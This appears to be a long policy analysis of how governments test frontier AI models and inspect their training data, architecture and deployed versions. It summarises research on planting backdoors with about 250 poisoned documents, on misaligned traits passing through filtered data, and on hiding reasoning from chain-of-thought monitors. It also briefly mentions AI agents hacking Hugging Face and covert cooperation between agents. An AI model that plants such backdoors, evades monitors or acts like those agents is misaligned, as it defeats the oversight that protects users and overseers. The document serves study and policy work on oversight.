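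The framework is narrow as well as voluntary. Its tests concern cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would probably not qualify for review. CAISI can still examine such a model under its own agreements. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security also overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

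By early August the administration had finished the framework, and it invited companies to the White House to discuss it. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the White House would not release the framework publicly.

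The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his firm had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and called the process "productive". The public therefore knows that a review took place and that the developer was content with it, but not how long the evaluators had, what they tested or whether they asked for changes.

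Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but there is much less reason to hide the procedural rules, such as who qualifies, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, and one of the group's staff argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

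The arrangement may also be unfair to smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the large developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A small developer that wants to cooperate would have to prepare for a review whose terms only its larger competitors know.

In late September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary agreement, covering internal controls and outside auditors. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord, signed two months after the order's framework was complete, therefore emphasised checks that companies arrange themselves. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights,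 asked what part government testing is supposed to play if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms.

The administration may be moving towards some obligations. Its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials would learn from such a report that something had gone wrong, but they would not get a model to test.

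### AISI: more money, the same dependence

The United Kingdom set up AISI in 2023. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article from reporter.gr on AISI's dispute with Washington, reports that the institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and that the government allocated £240 million to it in 2025. This makes AISI the best-funded government body of its kind.

AISI has no statutory right to see any model, but it has regularly received leading American models before their release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter in which he credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

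Early access has not always meant enough time. AISI was among the outside testers who had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its budget would have covered a longer evaluation, so a lack of money probably didn't cut the work short. No comparable figure appears to be public for the models AISI tested in 2026, so its access to Astra "before its release" could have lasted two days or two months.

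Members of Parliament have had trouble questioning AISI. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no confirmation until that week. The date AISI then proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. Parliament depends on AISI to describe models that AISI itself sees only with a developer's consent.

### How the EU obtained Mythos

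Many people can delay voluntary access, as the EU's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos shows. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 but restricted it to vetted organisations because it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. These organisations were to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers could exploit them. About 200 organisations, including the US government, were eligible for the preview. AISI was among the first testers outside the United States.

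The EU was not in this early group and lobbied to be included. In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that months of argument followed over the type and scope of that access. An offer to "test the model" leaves open which version the agency gets, whether it can switch off the safeguards, how many queries it may run and whom it may tell about the results.

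In June, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Mythos-class models and a related model called Fable. Anthropic responded by disabling the new models for everyone, days after their release, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

The order cut off ENISA, but some early testers kept the original preview, including the network company Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

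Security specialists asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models could find vulnerabilities and write working attacks, but argued that other available models could too, and that the controls therefore mainly handicapped defenders. The US government later eased the controls, but access for foreign institutions remained uncertain.

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was more than three months after Anthropic's offer and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after selected partners received it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and the Commission's spokesman acknowledged that ENISA would not get it.

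Tests of the older version are still useful. If ENISA finds that Mythos 5 can break into a common type of industrial controller, the owners of those controllers should act at once. A reassuring result is much less useful, because further training may have given Mythos 5.1 an ability that Mythos 5 lacked, and ENISA would have to repeat its tests to find out.

The access went to ENISA, which helps Europe defend its networks, and not to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. The Commission's compulsory powers had taken effect in August, but it attributed the access to "constructive engagement". Those powers might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and the Act mainly covers models that a provider puts on the European market.

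Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay. The company made its offer before the American order, and a restriction it had not chosen caused part of the three-month delay. Public accounts do not show how long the argument over scope would have taken without that restriction.

### Washington asks developers to hold models back

AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, probably because of a US request. In late September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

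A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. He described this as policy for "every new frontier model", because the developers are American. The policy has some logic, since a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each additional holder increases the risk of a leak.

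The time a second tester gets with a model depends on how long before launch the company finishes it. Suppose a company finishes a model five weeks before its planned launch. If American evaluators take their 30 days first, AISI has about five days left. AISI could test the model in parallel without slowing the launch, but a strict order of precedence rules this out. The June executive order already envisages federal access before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners".

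The request had no reported legal force, unlike the export restriction in June. A fuller Greek account of Politico's story, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, describes the companies as choosing between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. A developer that hopes for government contracts, or fears another export order, has good reason to treat such a request as more than advice.

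Anthropic appears to have complied. It said that only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, said Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model, although the other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1.

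OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test Astra before its release that same month. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI is the more open company, because Astra was intended for general release, whereas Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and the US government may have contacted the two companies at different times.

British officials played down the dispute and said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week proposing a leading role for AISI in global AI safety.

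The request may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), did not say whether AISI would now receive Mythos 5.1. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the report is correct, Washington both ended and restored AISI's early access, and AISI had no vote in either decision.

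In these cases the developer decided which version a government could test, and the two sides negotiated the scope of the tests. The timing depended on the launch date and, for foreign governments, on American approval. AISI faced the same limits despite its large budget and expertise, which gave developers a reason to want its help but did not entitle it to test a particular model.

### The case for voluntary access

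Agreements can give governments access sooner than legal powers can, and they are easier to revise. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, before the EU could enforce any of its rules on general-purpose models. When a new risk appears, a centre and a company can revise an agreement within weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a statute. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to allow this flexibility. Still, ENISA's three-month wait shows that voluntary access is fast only when the parties already agree on its terms.

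Another advantage is trust, because a company may speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine it. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been slower to share the non-public versions with the two institutes if they had expected each weakness in their safety filters to become evidence in a penalty case.

Developers also have their own reasons to want competent government testers. OpenAI has asked the US government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer praised the centre's sophisticated testing. A favourable government evaluation can reassure customers, and government specialists with classified knowledge can find dangers that a company would not know to look for.

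Companies have also voluntarily given governments models without safeguards, including unreleased ones, and CAISI says this happens often. The European Commission could probably demand similar access under EU law, but it had not publicly done so by early December 2026.

These advantages are greatest when the company and the government want the same tests. They shrink when a government wants something that would embarrass the company, help its competitors or delay a launch, which may be when independent evidence matters most. A legal right of access could serve as a fallback for such cases and leave ordinary testing to agreements. The EU is trying a version of this, with informal dialogue first and formal powers in reserve. But developers may become more guarded once they know that a friendly conversation can turn into an investigation.

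The British government has not committed itself either way. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

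That other committee soon asked Anthropic for the full text of a report by the evaluator METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had released the report only with redactions, and it refused the request because the missing passages could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that the company's reason for not publishing the passages did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for the full report by 11 December.

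## Why can governments usually not inspect training data?

The voluntary agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom focus on letting officials run a model. Officials there and in most other countries know about a model's training data mainly from what its developer writes. The EU and California require developers to publish some of this information, and American courts have forced one company to give access to the data itself. An authority that obtained a whole dataset would still have to search trillions of words, and a model can acquire traits from data that would look normal to any inspector.

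### What developers have to publish

In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. A provider states whether it used text, images, audio or video and gives the amount of each in broad bands. The highest band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The provider also names the main public datasets and says whether it used licensed material, its customers' data or AI-generated text.

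For material from the web, the provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and says when they ran. It also lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

An official can learn from such a list that a model drew heavily on a particular newspaper or forum, but not which pages the developer took or how many it later filtered out. Ranking by volume also makes the list more useful to copyright holders than to safety inspectors, because it will probably include a large publisher but omit a small website with instructions for attacking industrial equipment.

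California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the 12 topics that a developer must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
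- the number of data points, for which a range or estimate can be enough
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- whether it used synthetic data, which means data that a computer generated

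The law contains no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected California to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

The first summaries were very broad. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of data collection as around 2018. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also listed only general categories, such as public internet data.

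In the water-company case, a summary under the European template or AB 2013 would not have revealed the gap in the developer's filter, because neither requires a test of how well the filters worked.

### How much companies disclose in practice

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies' public disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. Some of this fall may reflect stricter scoring, because the team made several indicators harder to meet, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

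Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data. Twelve cover how a company acquired it, including the five largest sources of each type and what the company paid for licensed material. Three cover processing, and five cover properties such as size, languages and subject matter. Two of these last five matter especially to an inspector: whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether the company describes the data well enough for an outsider to rebuild it.

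Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and they scored poorly on both its acquisition and its properties. Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released weights but still finished in the bottom half of the overall ranking. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

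IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests that much of this secrecy is a choice. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask where a model's data came from. The four companies that focus on business customers earned about five times as many points as the rest on the resources used to build models, including data and computing power.

Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. If a model has already seen the questions in a test, its score may overstate its ability. A government tester with a searchable copy of the data could check whether it contains the questions. Without a copy, the tester has to write new questions or trust the developer.

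The index measures only what companies tell the public. A company with a low score may still have shown its data to a government in confidence, though there is little public evidence that any frontier company has.

### xAI's case for secrecy

xAI is suing California to stop it from enforcing AB 2013 against the company. Its request for a temporary block, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is also one of the fullest public explanations of why a developer wants to keep its data secret.

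xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It gives the example of legal texts. Every developer knows that courts publish their rulings, but some also use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, or assemble collections of legal briefs that are not public. A rival who learned of such a source could acquire it too. Knowing the size of a dataset would help the rival judge what it lacked, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI considers most valuable.

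xAI says that even its employees can open only the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires. This could complicate the European Commission's power to demand the same access as a provider's staff, because there may be no employee who can open every dataset.

xAI argues that forced publication would unconstitutionally take its property without compensation and compel it to speak. It also argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because the law does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. The company adds that consumers care about how a model performs and that only competitors would benefit from the details.

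California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, and that they help people judge where a system's biases and limitations come from. It also argues that xAI has not identified any trade secret that the company would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief in support of the law. The institute argues that accurate information about commercial products deserves a relaxed standard of review, and that the law does not seem to burden xAI unduly.

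On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to temporarily block the law. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI's need for secrecy only partly excuses the lack of detail, because it could have given the court specific examples under seal. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but a temporary block requires more than a possibility.

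xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and referred to their recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them, Danielle Forrest, nevertheless asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish remained in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins it.

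Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls California's rule modest on its face, but the case could affect more than that rule. If requiring even a general summary is a taking of property, lawmakers will hesitate to demand anything more detailed.

Confidential inspection by a government should be easier to defend than public disclosure. xAI describes harm from competitors reading the information, and officials bound to secrecy are not competitors. The company relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data in which the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. But the Court also ruled against Monsanto on data that Monsanto had submitted to the government knowing that officials might later disclose it. Information could still leak from a confidential inspection. Charnock and colleagues point out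 that evaluators who work with several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

### Copyright, personal data and suppliers

Developers also have reasons to worry about showing the data to the government itself, and one is the risk of copyright lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. A developer that describes its sources precisely may give rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. Showing the data to a regulator in confidence only partly removes this risk, because the regulator's notes and findings could later become evidence too.

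Training data also contains personal information. Web pages include names, addresses and accounts of people's illnesses, and many developers train on what users type into their products. A company can fairly object to letting outsiders browse it. Data protection law usually permits disclosure to an authority with a legal right to the data, so the objection is stronger against a voluntary inspection than against a formal order.

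Developers license archives from news publishers and online platforms, and buy examples written by specialists. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders know little about these agreements, including their total cost. Confidentiality clauses in these contracts may prevent a developer from showing the material to a government that asks for it, but they commonly make an exception for disclosure that the law requires.

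A legal power to inspect training data would solve much of the difficulty with privacy and contracts. It would help less with copyright, and might make developers more reluctant to record where their data came from.

### Inspection under a court order

Private litigants have seen training data that governments have not. In its motion, xAI cites a September 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by book authors, as proof that courts treat such data as secret. The order also allowed the authors' representatives to inspect OpenAI's data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access, after signing confidentiality agreements. They could take notes but not copy the data.

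The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, also obtained a supervised inspection. OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers and experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for searching the training datasets. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that the newspapers' teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month.

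On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased search data that the experts had stored on one of the machines. They recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the experts could not use it to show where the articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

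These cases show that a developer can open its data to hostile outsiders without publishing it, but how well the inspection works depends heavily on the arrangements. The inspectors worked on machines that OpenAI controlled, and they lost about a week's work to an error there. The newspapers' lawyers concluded that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data, which is a problem for anyone who wants an independent check.

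A safety inspector would also have a harder task than the lawyers, who knew the exact text of the articles they were looking for. An official concerned about cyberattacks may not know what the harmful documents look like or which language they are in. American courts order such inspections to settle a particular dispute, so nobody can use one just to find out whether a model is dangerous.

### Tens of thousands of years of reading

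Training datasets can be too large for inspectors to read in full. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for a model family a year later. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read them. Ten thousand inspectors working normal hours would need more than 40 years.

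An inspector therefore has to search the data by computer, which is technically feasible for text. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models together with their training data. In 2025 its researchers released OLMoTrace, a tool that links a model's answer to documents in that data, which totals several trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace uses an index that sorts every position in the dataset by the words that follow it, somewhat as a dictionary sorts its entries, so a computer can find any phrase without scanning the whole dataset. When a model gives an answer, the tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps those that are long and unusual enough to be informative, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the conversation. This takes a few seconds.

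With such a tool, the inspectors in the water-company case could copy a suspicious instruction from the model's answer and check whether it came from a manual that the filter should have removed. They could also search for the title of a known manual in each language. The index is large but affordable. A paper on the underlying method gives a size of about 7 bytes per token, so an index of 15 trillion tokens would take up about 105 terabytes.

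OLMoTrace finds only exact matches. If a model has learned a technique from 50 documents and paraphrases it, the tool may find no matching passage. A match is also weak evidence that the document caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. The tool also needs the complete training dataset, which few leading developers publish.

### How researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B

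LAION-5B, an open collection of almost 6 billion links to images with captions, shows what outsiders can find when they have the data. A German non-profit compiled it from web pages, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

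Thiel could not look through the images himself, because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime. He used the dataset's own safety scores to select suspicious entries and sent the links to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He then looked for entries that closely resembled confirmed matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

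No user of an image generator could have established from its pictures alone that LAION-5B contained entries for abusive images, because a generator may produce such an image by combining things it learned from lawful ones. Researchers could find the entries because the dataset was public, but they also needed the right method and the right partners. LAION-5B had been public since 2022, and developers had trained on it before anyone reported the entries.

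The method also worked because police and child-protection groups maintain databases of known images. No comparable database lists every text that might help an attacker disable a water pump.

### China's sample of 4,000

China has the most concrete rules on checking the content of training data. A technical document called TC260-003 introduced them in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. Providers of public generative AI services follow these rules in the security assessments they submit to the authorities.

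Officials normally see the results of sampling tests on training data, but not the samples, because the provider can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do so. Before and after collecting data from a source, the provider checks it for illegal or harmful content, and should not use the source if more than 5% of the material fails. The provider then draws a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the complete training data for people to read, and at least 96% must pass. It also runs keyword lists and automatic classifiers over a random sample of at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass.

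A sample of 4,000 items is enough to estimate how common a problem is. If 5% of a dataset is banned material, about 200 of the sampled items will be too, and the provider will fail. This suits a government that wants to keep most political content within its rules.

A random sample of 4,000 documents would probably miss a small number of very harmful ones. Suppose that a dataset has a billion documents and 250 of them are harmful, or one in 4 million. The chance that the sample includes any of them is about one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the readers would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would occupy more than 100 people for a year.

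The automated sample is much more likely to include them, since ten per cent of the dataset would contain about 25 of the 250 documents. But the software can recognise them only if someone has described the danger in advance. Even if it flagged all 25, that many among 100 million items would not noticeably change the pass rate. An inspector looking for rare dangers would need a rule requiring follow-up on individual findings.

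### Why 250 documents can matter

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment that Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published in October 2025. The researchers planted documents in training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user enters a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough in models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest.

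In this experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the dataset. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large datasets harder to poison. If the finding also holds for frontier models, random sampling becomes less likely to catch an attack as datasets grow, while the attacker's work stays the same.

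The backdoor in the experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack, might require more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Later training could also weaken a backdoor. The result is therefore a warning that a small amount of poisoned data may be enough, but it doesn't give inspectors a reliable threshold.

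Full access would help against some attacks of this kind. An inspector could search for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated documents, or trace a suspicious batch back to one website, but an attacker who knew about such searches could vary the wording. Publishing a detailed list of sources would also show attackers which websites to target.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

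Even an inspector who could read every document would miss some problems. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls. They had the teacher write sequences of numbers and removed anything that did not fit a strict format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on only the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

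The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to behave badly and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, including recommendations of violence, while students trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about mathematics.

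AI models could not reliably find signs of the traits in the data when the researchers asked them to. The traits seem to pass from teacher to student because the two models are similar. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output also moves its weights towards the other's, whatever the output is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for a single, very small step of training.

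The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Traits are therefore less likely to spread this way through web text written by an unrelated company's model. The finding is less reassuring about training within a company, where developers often use one model to write training data for a closely related one.

Inspecting training data is still worthwhile because most known problems leave visible traces in it, and in a 2025 auditing experiment it helped teams discover a model's hidden objective. But for data written by an AI model, an inspector also needs to know which model wrote it, which weights that model started from and how it behaved in tests. The European template already requires some information about the models used to generate synthetic data, while AB 2013 only requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data.

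## Why can governments usually not choose or check a model's architecture?

Government control over a model's architecture could mean prescribing a design, approving one before anyone uses it, or verifying that the design in use matches the developer's description. Prescribing or approving designs limits what companies may build. Verifying them leaves that choice to companies but requires access that governments usually lack.

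No law in force in the EU, China or California specifies how developers must design a general-purpose model, and New York's coming act won't either. Requirements for prior approval are almost as rare. China's security assessment comes closest to one, but it covers data and content, not architecture. The American review framework of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing.

### The law counts computing power

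Governments mostly decide which models need close supervision by how much computing power was used to train them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order, since revoked, and finds that neither imposes any duty based on the computing a model does when it answers. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. Other duties in these laws concern a model's abilities or the developer's procedures for managing risk.

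A threshold of this kind is neutral between designs. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the legislature does not have to predict which architectures will be dangerous. The weakness is that design affects how much capability a developer gets from each operation. In a hypothetical case from Ansari, a model that answers in a single pass needs 10^26 training operations to reach a capability, while one that makes up for less training by reasoning at length or trying many answers needs only 10^24. The second model would fall well below the European threshold despite having the same capability.

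The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can place a model in the most closely supervised group on grounds that include its number of parameters, a feature of its architecture. Otherwise, European officials learn about a model's architecture mainly from the confidential documentation that providers must keep. The Code of Practice mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure that a developer might adopt.

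### How developers stopped publishing their designs

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and gave the width of each layer. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the architecture, model size, hardware and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Other leading developers of closed models also stopped publishing such details or had never published them.

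Both reasons have some force. A more efficient design is valuable to competitors, and it also lets people who take no precautions build a powerful model for less money. As with training data, these reasons are much weaker objections to confidential disclosure to a regulator.

The long system cards that developers now publish with new models mostly report tests. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a few paragraphs about filtering data and teaching the model to reason, but doesn't give the number of layers or parameters. The public learned of Astra's most disputed design feature from a news report two days before the launch. According to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then promised to share more about the architecture later.

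Pachocki wrote that the computation in Astra and other current frontier models is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Depth here means the number of consecutive processing steps. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can convert this comparison into a number of layers.

Outsiders can occasionally work out part of a model's design. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of several OpenAI models by analysing the word probabilities that the company's interface returned. For two older models, this cost less than $20. The method relied on a detail of the interface that developers could remove, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

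Some private organisations now have more access than governments usually do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, none of them a government body. Their access can include source code and technical documentation, but OpenAI decides what each assessment needs.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

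Suppose AISI tests a model through its interface in June. In August the company starts serving a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits and costs less to run. The product keeps its name and its answers look much the same, so AISI would have no reason to check whether compression had weakened the model's refusals.

Models give varied answers to the same question, so a tester has to compare many answers statistically to tell whether a model has been altered. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. In trials with altered models, the test typically caught the change about three times in four.

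A test of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models found that 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had released. A model's name is therefore weak evidence of what a service is running. The mismatches do not establish bad faith, because compression, a software error or an undisclosed setting could explain each one.

The test worked because Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could compare against the original. With a closed model, only the developer has the original weights. A government institute could save the answers from its own evaluation and repeat the questions later. It might then discover that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether it mattered for safety.

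A provider trying to avoid detection could make the test much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on a model's text had difficulty detecting compressed copies and models swapped in for only some requests. If one request in ten goes to a different model, the statistical difference shrinks to a tenth, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. Word probabilities gave a clearer signal, but many providers do not return them, and a dishonest provider could falsify them.

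Hardware attestation would avoid this guessing. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the chip loads a model in a protected mode, it computes a short fingerprint of the software and the weights and signs it with the key. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint. If AISI had recorded the fingerprint in June, it could ask for a new one in August and compare the two. The signature would also have to cover the model's answers, since a provider could otherwise attest one model and serve another.

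Ansari considers this feasible within two or three years. Nvidia's recent AI chips support protected computing, and Google and Amazon sell protected machines, but none of the large providers he examined offers attestation through the interface customers use to query a model. He attributes this more to product decisions than to missing technology. Cryptographic proofs could in theory serve the same purpose without requiring trust in a chip maker, but for frontier models they would take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is commercially practical.

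Even when attestation works, a fingerprint shows only that two models are identical, not how either is built, so someone still has to inspect the original. Developers also update their models often, and each update would need a new fingerprint and perhaps a new evaluation. Ansari doesn't rate any of the mechanisms he studied as adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

### Readable and hidden reasoning

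Whether a model reasons in text or in numbers greatly affects how well people can oversee it. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more steps than there are layers, the model can write an intermediate result, read it back and continue. This written working is called the chain of thought. In the water-company case, inspectors who read the chain of thought might find a remark that the model should pretend not to know how the control system works.

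A model's layers work with long lists of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, does more of its work in this form because it sends the numbers through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the Astra dispute, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The input passes through eight layers in total, although the model has the weights of only four.

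Looped models are attractive because they can cost less. According to Kahn, studies have found that they can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Their hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, and American companies have accused Chinese companies of training models on the written reasoning of American models.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that current models often have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, because a single pass through the layers cannot hold enough steps. A model that must use text as working memory cannot easily keep a complicated plan out of that text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but a developer could train this habit away.

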